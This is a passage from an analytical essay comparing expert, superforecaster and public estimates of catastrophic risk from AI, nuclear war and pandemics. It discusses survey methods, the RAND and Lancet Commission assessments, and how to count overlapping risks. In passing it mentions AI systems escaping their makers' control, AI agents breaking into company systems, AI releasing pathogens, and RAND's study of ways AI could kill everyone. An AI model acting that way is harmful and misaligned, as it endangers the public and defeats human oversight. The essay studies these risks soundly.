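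The AI results give some reason to trust the experts more about how fast AI improves. They aren't four independent tests, though, since one mistake about the pace of language models would make all four forecasts wrong. They also measure ability, so someone could have predicted the gold medal exactly and still been wrong about whether AI is dangerous. The results do undermine low estimates that assumed advanced AI was far away. Someone who gave 0.38% for that reason should now raise it, and the survey about 2070 suggests a new figure of roughly 1%, still well below the experts' figure.

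Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Group medians were considerably more accurate than individuals. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat the trend forecast.

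The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were neither the most nor the least worried about extinction. The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe.

### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

In 2024 the institute ran a larger study of nuclear risk alone, with 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked them how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045 (*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). The tournament's threshold was about 80 times higher.

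| Group | Number | Median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

If the yearly risk stayed constant, the specialists' median would imply about a 22% chance over a century and the superforecasters' about 5%. Both fall within the 2% to 39% range Hellman calculated for full-scale war from a chain of crises, though he was estimating a narrower kind of event.

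The superforecasters' 2024 answers fit poorly with those from the 2022 tournament. In 2022, the superforecasters' median probability of a nuclear catastrophe killing over 800 million people by 2050 was 1.83%, or about 0.07% a year. In 2024, the median for one killing over 10 million was about 0.05% a year. The 2024 figure should be higher, because any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. The two samples differed, and the tournament took place in the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may explain the mismatch. Even so, the mismatch shows that changing the panel and the year can affect a forecast more than changing the death threshold 80-fold.

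The researchers also asked how the risk of a catastrophe would change if various events happened by 2030. The median specialist said that fighting between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the risk, and gave such fighting a 5% chance. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which they gave a 25% chance, would roughly double it. About half the specialists thought an accidental nuclear explosion would raise the risk, but roughly 15% of participants thought it would lower the risk because the shock would make governments act.

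Conditional answers like these have to obey a rule. If C is a catastrophe and E is some other event, then

P(C) = P(E) × P(C given E) + P(not E) × P(C given not E)

so the overall forecast must lie between the two conditional ones. A third of the participants gave at least one answer that broke this rule or contradicted their written reasons. Williams and colleagues removed those answers, which made up less than 5% of the total. The survey took nine hours at the median, so some slips are understandable, but it is a reminder that even careful people find such numbers hard to handle.

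The study is probably most useful for comparing policies, because someone who thinks the overall risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 18% can agree that a policy would cut it by a quarter. The median specialist thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of the nuclear states would reduce the risk by that much, and that six policies together would halve it, but gave the network only a 15% chance of being set up. President Xi's proposal in Shenzhen in November 2026 resembles this network, though the one in the survey would include all nine nuclear powers.

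Williams and colleagues wrote directly to 514 specialists. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 had enough experience and 110 finished the first survey. Some came through advertisements, so the response rate is uncertain, but most of those contacted directly did not take part. A quarter of the specialists were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan. Very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the wars they were assessing would begin.

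### Disease, and a case where evidence narrowed the gap

The tournament's biological specialists gave extinction from an engineered pathogen a probability 100 times higher than the superforecasters did. But when the organisers asked how many biological attacks would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, the specialists' median answer was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.2. Williams suggests that this inconsistency arose because one or both groups had not connected their overall estimates with the ways a disaster could happen. The specialists may also have been thinking of routes that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

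For natural disease, participants could start from a historical record, but they forecast a much lower risk than it suggested. Several teams calculated that the past frequency of epidemics that killed over 1% of humanity within five years implied a 20% to 24% chance of another by 2100. The median forecast was 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among specialists, mainly because participants expected modern medicine to contain such an epidemic. If they overrated medicine, these forecasts are several times too low.

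The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked 46 specialists and 22 skilled forecasters about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

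Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it in April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the specialists' answers then implied a risk five times their baseline.

The specialists' estimates should not be taken so literally, because a written test measures knowledge, and they had to guess how much a lack of knowledge limits an attacker. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested part of that guess and found that language models gave beginners no clear benefit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters had predicted this result better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They thought the risk would double if a future trial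 found that models made beginners five times as successful.

The two sides' estimates also moved noticeably closer together after they saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts. Four months of argument in 2022 had not achieved this. The trial wasn't conclusive, but its result was a new fact that neither side had chosen. No comparable experiment exists for extinction from AI, so forecasts about it may stay far apart until someone finds a smaller question that both sides accept as relevant.

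Specialists also thought safeguards would reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safety filters and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach more people than tournaments, but each respondent gives the questions far less thought. For an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts when machines would reach a high level of intelligence. The median respondent gave even odds of this happening by 2040 to 2050. Respondents also thought there was about a one in three chance that the later development of superintelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

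The research group AI Impacts has run several larger surveys. In its 2023 survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered at least some questions. Some were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who received that question.

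The mean is higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high figures, while half gave 5% or less. A newspaper can truthfully report either number. The median better describes a typical researcher, while the mean is closer to what an insurer would use if every respondent's view counted equally.

Wording also had a large effect. The median rose to 10% when a different group answered a question about the same outcome that specified humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The two medians are inconsistent, since losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

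Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied. Suppose 38% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more. The true share among everyone contacted would then be about 6% if none of the others would have done the same, and about 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey can't show where in that range the true share falls.

These figures also aren't comparable with the tournament's. The tournament's AI specialists gave 3% for extinction by 2100, while the AI Impacts question had no deadline and included disempowerment as well as extinction. Its median of 5% therefore doesn't show that researchers in general worry more than those specialists did.

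The format of the answer can matter even more than the question. Before the tournament's results came out, the institute asked some members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds of "1 in" some number. Commenters on the announcement point out that the answers given as odds were about a million times lower. The people asked for odds had also seen examples of very unlikely events, which may have caused much of the difference. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, because they were more used to the subject or to probabilities. That is likely, but even if the effect were a thousand times weaker, their answers in the two formats would still differ by a factor of a thousand.

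Language models' estimates vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models are trained on much of the same text, presumably including Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, so their agreement adds little evidence.

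### Who becomes an expert on catastrophe

People who already worry about a danger are more likely to study it, and the tournament's recruitment probably strengthened this effect. Its organisers advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum with the post *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Effective altruism is a movement whose members often work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

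The forecasts show some signs of this selection. Participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that their estimates reflect a general outlook as well as knowledge of a particular danger. The 14 specialists in existential risk put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.7%, compared with 0.55% for the 13 nuclear specialists and 0.19% for the other experts. The difference between the two groups of specialists could easily be chance, because both groups are so small.

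A public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk is an extreme case of self-selection. Before it began, the audience's median answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was between 40% and 60%. This can't be taken as the general public's view, because people chose to attend. Experts also choose their subjects, though over a longer time, so self-selection may affect their answers too.

Selection doesn't fully explain specialists' estimates. Biological specialists gave natural pandemics a slightly lower chance of causing a catastrophe than superforecasters did. Among regional specialists in the 2024 nuclear study, only those who studied Korea were clearly more likely than others to name the region they studied as the source of a catastrophe. Specialists may also worry because of something they have learned.

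Superforecasters are also a selected group, chosen mostly for their accuracy on political and economic questions, where expecting little change is often right. That expectation worked well for questions about biological attacks but badly for those about AI. One commenter on the tournament notes that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gives higher risks from AI than the average superforecaster. Samotsvety is one small group, so this is limited evidence, but it makes it harder to treat 0.38% as the view of skilled forecasters in general.

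### Skill over a century

The evidence that some people forecast better than others comes mainly from questions with answers one to six months away, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. There is a little evidence for longer periods. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that ran up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This is encouraging for forecasts of nuclear proliferation, but proliferation changes slowly and has a history to learn from, while extinction has no such history and AI is changing fast.

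Skilled forecasters can disagree enormously about rare events, even when they are looking only a month ahead. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear attack on London in the following month. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the highest estimate was 0.02% and the lowest was 0.000000005%, about four million times smaller. All eight had excellent records, and all correctly expected that no attack would come.

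Waiting until 2100 will not resolve the tournament's main disagreement either. The experts gave a 6% chance of extinction by then, and the superforecasters 1%. If humanity is still here in 2101, the odds that the superforecasters were closer to the truth will rise by a factor of

(1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.06) = 0.99 / 0.94 ≈ 1.05

If humanity survives, someone who began by thinking each group equally likely to be right would give the superforecasters about a 51% chance. Extinction would shift the odds to six to one in favour of the experts, but nobody would be alive to observe it.

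## Assessments by public bodies and dangers that overlap

Ord and the tournament forecasters gave every danger a probability. Two recent comparisons from outside existential risk research did not rank the dangers that way. One is a review for the American government, and the other is by a commission of health researchers.

### RAND's review for the US government

In 2022 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency FEMA to assess the catastrophic risks of the next 30 years. RAND's resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews published research on six dangers. It concludes that the overall risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the coming decade.

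| Danger | Next decade | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Apparently rising | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Pandemics | Apparently rising | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
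| Climate change | Apparently rising | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Supervolcanoes | Constant or falling | One super-eruption in about 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, poor on when, where and their global effects |
| Asteroids and comets | Constant or falling | One 3-kilometre object in about 10 million years | Geological record and telescope surveys |

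Human activity is driving the four rising risks. Willis and colleagues name the rate of technological change and the maturity of global governance among the main influences, which is close to the pacing problem. But they were summarising other people's research, so their agreement with it is not new evidence. A trend also doesn't show how large a risk is. A rising risk might still be far less likely than a super-eruption, which has a steady chance of about 0.2% in the next 30 years.

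Willis and colleagues say they did not use probabilities to compare the six dangers because the evidence for several of them is too thin. AI is entirely new, super-eruptions are rare and long past, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. Asking experts for estimates in a structured way would probably not help with such new or poorly understood risks, so the team would have little confidence in a probability from any source. They also thought that a single scale would obscure more than it showed, because the dangers arise in such different ways.

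They asked the same questions about each danger instead: how it could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. They use solar storms, which are not among the six, to show how this helps. Even without knowing the yearly chance of a severe storm, a government can see that high-voltage transformers take a long time to make. It can stockpile them or install equipment that shuts the grid down when a storm is coming.

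This works well for finding useful precautions but less well for dividing a budget. A government that spends ten times as much on pandemics as on AI has implicitly compared the two. The assessment also makes judgements about the risks, even though it doesn't rank them. Its summary says that ecological damage from a nuclear war could result in human extinction. In its later study of ways an AI could kill everyone, RAND concluded that launching every warhead in the world would probably not cause extinction. The two conclusions may conflict less than they seem to, because "could" is compatible with almost any probability, but nobody can tell how much they conflict without a probability estimate.

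Pielke drew up his own ranking from the assessment and pointed out that the assessment does not identify climate change as an existential risk.

### Seventeen threats to health

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* billed the session as a new framework for setting priorities. The Commission names 17 threats, of which only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI have what it calls "extinction potential" this century.

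The other 15 include climate change, natural pandemics and conventional war, but also smoking, obesity, high blood pressure and income inequality. According to *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026), the Commission began with conflict, climate change and pandemics and widened the list later. It compared the threats by estimating the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) that each could cost, under current trends and under alternative scenarios. The standard definition is

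DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with an illness × its severity)

where severity runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Ten years with an illness rated 0.2 count as two lost years.

Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity's Future* explains that the 15 threats were selected because each could cause the loss of more than a billion disability-adjusted life years by 2100, and because measures exist that could reduce that loss. The second criterion may be why supervolcanoes are missing, since Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent an eruption.

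If eight billion people died with an average of 40 years left, the loss would be roughly 320 billion DALYs. Weighted by its probability, extinction passes the one-billion mark only if its chance is above 1 in 320, or about 0.3%. The superforecasters' estimate for AI, 0.38%, is just above that level, while their estimate for nuclear weapons, 0.074%, is below it. Nuclear war would still qualify because wars that leave survivors are much more likely. The expected deaths calculated at the start from the superforecasters' medians, 44 million for AI and 37 million for nuclear weapons, come to about 1.8 billion and 1.5 billion DALYs.

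For comparison, the Commission estimates that if rich countries cut most or all of their health aid to poorer ones, the loss could reach 1.5 billion DALYs. It also finds that limiting warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C could avert 1.89 billion DALYs. These figures are for particular scenarios and are not weighted by how likely those scenarios are. This matters a good deal for climate change, because Willis and colleagues put the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1%.

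On this measure, AI and nuclear war may be no worse than a failure of health aid. The result depends heavily on whether future people count. My calculation's 40 years per person covers only people already alive, whereas Willis and colleagues cite an argument that there could be 80 trillion people in the future. If they all count equally, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save an expected eight billion lives, as many as there are people today. The political scientist Joseph Nye called that sort of reasoning a dictatorship of future generations over the present one.

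The Commission and RAND also disagree about whether a familiar cause of death can be a catastrophe. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, enough to meet one definition of a global catastrophe that Willis and colleagues discuss. They exclude such diseases because civilization has continued in spite of them, and they are looking for new events that might make it collapse. That is the right choice for a study of collapse, but it would be a strange one for a health minister, since cancer at that rate kills 800 million people in 80 years.

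An editorial in The Lancet calls the likelihood of both extinction threats low. The Commission provides separate support for ranking AI and nuclear war first only if its judgements of likelihood have a separate source. If it took its AI probabilities from the 2022 tournament, its agreement with the tournament is not additional evidence for that ranking.

### What the public fears

RAND also surveyed Americans about the same six dangers in *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*. Public opinion is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it affects which dangers governments act on.

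James Hammitt, who studies risk at Harvard, says that people fear new risks more than familiar ones. If so, the public might overrate the danger of AI compared with nuclear war. However, Willis and colleagues cite psychological research showing that dread strongly affects how people perceive risk. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and unfair, and that they did not choose. Novelty is a separate dimension, and Willis and colleagues write that people tend to see more risk in dreaded hazards that they believe are well understood.

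In a 2023 American poll, an estimated 42% of adults picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction, while about 8% picked a pandemic and 4% picked AI. Nuclear war is both dreadful and familiar, so dread explains this result better than novelty does. However, the poll came well before AI agents broke into companies' systems in 2026, and opinions may have changed.

The way pollsters ask a question also affects the answers, because a list of dangers can remind people of some they would never have thought of. Rethink Priorities (2024) therefore asked roughly 1,500 British adults to answer a question about extinction risks in their own words.

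People's feelings do not keep up with the size of a disaster. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this "psychic numbing", in which each further increase in deaths produces a smaller reaction. Willis and colleagues quote the Nobel laureate Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one person in trouble but could talk with a smile about the destruction of great cities, because he could not multiply one person's suffering by a hundred million. Someone who feels much the same about 800 million deaths and eight billion will not much care about the difference between a global catastrophe and extinction. The superforecasters' ranking of AI and nuclear war, however, depends on that difference.

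### One disaster under two headings

Many catastrophes would involve more than one danger, but all these comparisons assume that each belongs to only one. RAND's assessment covers six dangers, and its entry on AI begins with AI making three of the others worse: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

The Lancet Commission has the same difficulty. Common Dreams quotes its analysis, which puts AI-designed biological weapons under the malicious use of AI but lists "AI deployment of nuclear weapons" among the causes of nuclear conflict. It also counts loss of control as a form of malicious use, although an AI can escape its makers' control without a malicious user. The full list, which appears in Business Today's *Humanity's 2100 survival warning*, has an entry for natural pandemics but no obvious place for a pathogen engineered without AI.

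This can determine which danger ranks higher. Suppose that over a century there is a 1% chance of catastrophe from a pandemic that AI helped someone create, 1% from any other engineered pandemic, and 1% from AI acting without a pathogen. For simplicity, suppose also that at most one happens, so the total is 3%.

| Where AI-assisted pandemics go | AI | Engineered pandemics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
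| Under AI | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Under pandemics | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Under both | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In the top row, AI is twice as dangerous as engineered pandemics, and in the next it is half as dangerous, although the underlying risks are the same in both rows. In the last row the two are equal, but adding them counts the overlap twice and overstates the total by a third.

More generally, let a be the risk from AI alone, p the risk from other engineered pandemics and s the risk they share. Moving s from one heading to the other can reverse the order whenever

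|a − p| < s

so the bookkeeping matters most when the separate risks are close together and the shared one is large.

Counting this overlap differently could change the published rankings. The tournament's specialists gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction and engineered pathogens 1%. If more than one of AI's three percentage points involved an engineered pathogen, counting that part under pathogens instead would put pathogens first. Ord's ranking would also reverse if more than a third of his 10% for AI involved engineered pathogens. Neither seems far-fetched, since RAND later found that pathogens were among the more worrying methods an AI could use to try to kill everyone.

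Ord's ranking of AI above nuclear war is much harder to overturn this way. About half of his AI risk would have to come from nuclear weapons, and he doubts that they could kill everybody. The superforecasters' ranking for global catastrophe, with nuclear weapons at 4% and AI at 2.13%, is less secure. It would reverse if slightly under a quarter of the nuclear risk came from wars that AI systems started, and that share were counted as AI risk instead. The comparison between human-made and natural dangers would barely change, because most of the overlaps are between human-made dangers.

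One fix is to give AI-assisted pandemics a separate row. Another is to estimate how far the total risk would fall if one cause were removed, rather than assign each disaster to a single heading. In the example, removing AI would lower the total by two percentage points, and so would removing engineered pathogens. These reductions add up to more than the total because removing either cause would prevent the disasters that require both. The same overlap is familiar in medicine. If a smoker who worked with asbestos gets lung cancer, avoiding either smoking or asbestos might have prevented it.

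That question is complicated because some attackers would succeed without AI. If half of them would, AI adds only half a point to the shared risk, and removing AI would lower the total by 1.5 points instead of two. Still, the question helps with decisions. Suppliers of synthetic DNA who screen their customers could reduce both kinds of engineered pandemic, which account for two of the three points in the example, regardless of how the AI-assisted kind is classified. A filter that stops a chatbot from answering dangerous biological questions could reduce only the AI-assisted kind.

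### When one disaster weakens the response to another

Dangers can also overlap in time. Some researchers use the word "polycrisis" for crises in several global systems that become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. Willis and colleagues write that a collapse of civilization could lead to extinction if the survivors were unable to protect themselves from something like an asteroid, or if they were left with nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens.

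If civilisation collapsed for 1,000 years and nobody tracked asteroids, an asteroid strike would be less worrying than a super-eruption. An asteroid over 1 kilometre wide hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, so the chance of a strike during the collapse is about 0.2%, and it would probably leave survivors. The chance of a super-eruption is higher, at about 6%, but humans survived several when they had only stone tools.

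Human-made dangers could arrive much sooner, and one may make another more likely. Suppose a large nuclear war and a severe engineered pandemic each have a 10% chance of happening this century. If they are unrelated, the chance of both is 1%. If a war would raise the chance of the pandemic to 30%, for instance because governments revive weapons programmes or laboratories lose power, the chance of both is

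0.1 × 0.3 = 3%

If two disasters would each leave survivors on their own but might kill everyone together, a table of separate extinction risks would wrongly show zero for both. Arguing about which of the two is worse would not help.

The influenza of 1918 is a partial precedent for overlapping disasters. It spread through army camps and troopships at the end of a world war, with terrible results, but came nowhere near ending civilization, so two disasters at once do not necessarily bring extinction closer. Willis and colleagues have low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe becomes a collapse, or a collapse becomes an extinction, but they add that this does not mean the probability is low.

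Cascades probably matter more for nuclear war than for the other dangers, because a nuclear war would destroy hospitals, governments and trade within days. Ord's low figure for nuclear war leaves most of this out, because he counts the wider effects of great-power war separately. The same reasoning also raises the estimated risk from AI if AI's main effect is to make other disasters worse. I see no good way to tell which of the two estimates should rise more.

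### Technology that lowers other risks

A fair account of technology's dangers also has to subtract the disasters it prevents. Willis and colleagues use the term "net risk" for the risk that remains after counting the benefits of something dangerous and the precautions against it, and they apply it to AI, pandemics and climate change. The concept matters less for asteroids and volcanoes, which have no benefits to weigh.

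Asteroid deflection is the clearest case of technology reducing a natural danger, since people could do nothing without telescopes and spacecraft. But astronomers have already ruled out most large asteroids as threats, so little risk remains. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Because the natural risk is so small, even a slight chance of misuse could cancel the benefit.

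Vaccines protect against a much larger danger, and developing them faster would help against both natural and engineered diseases. If AI speeds up that work, a table that lists each danger separately will make AI look worse than it is, because part of AI's benefit will be counted as a lower risk from pandemics while all of its dangers are counted under AI.

Whether AI would lower the total risk depends partly on the size of its own risk. Ord's estimates for everything except AI combine to about 8.7% over the century. An AI that ended all those dangers but carried the 10% risk he assigns it would leave the century slightly more dangerous than it would be without AI. If AI's own risk were 1%, it would only have to remove about a tenth of the other risk to leave the total unchanged. Over a longer period, the calculation favours AI more. If the other dangers stayed at 8.7% every century, they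 would come to about 17% over two centuries, which is more than a single 10% risk that ended them for good. This is the argument for speed again, and it still depends on AI ending the other dangers, when it might make engineered pandemics worse.

Some protections help against several dangers and could do almost no harm. A nuclear war, a super-eruption or a large asteroid impact could ruin harvests by blocking sunlight. Stored food and ways of producing more without normal harvests would help people survive any of these disasters, so a government could fund both without deciding which disaster poses the greatest danger.
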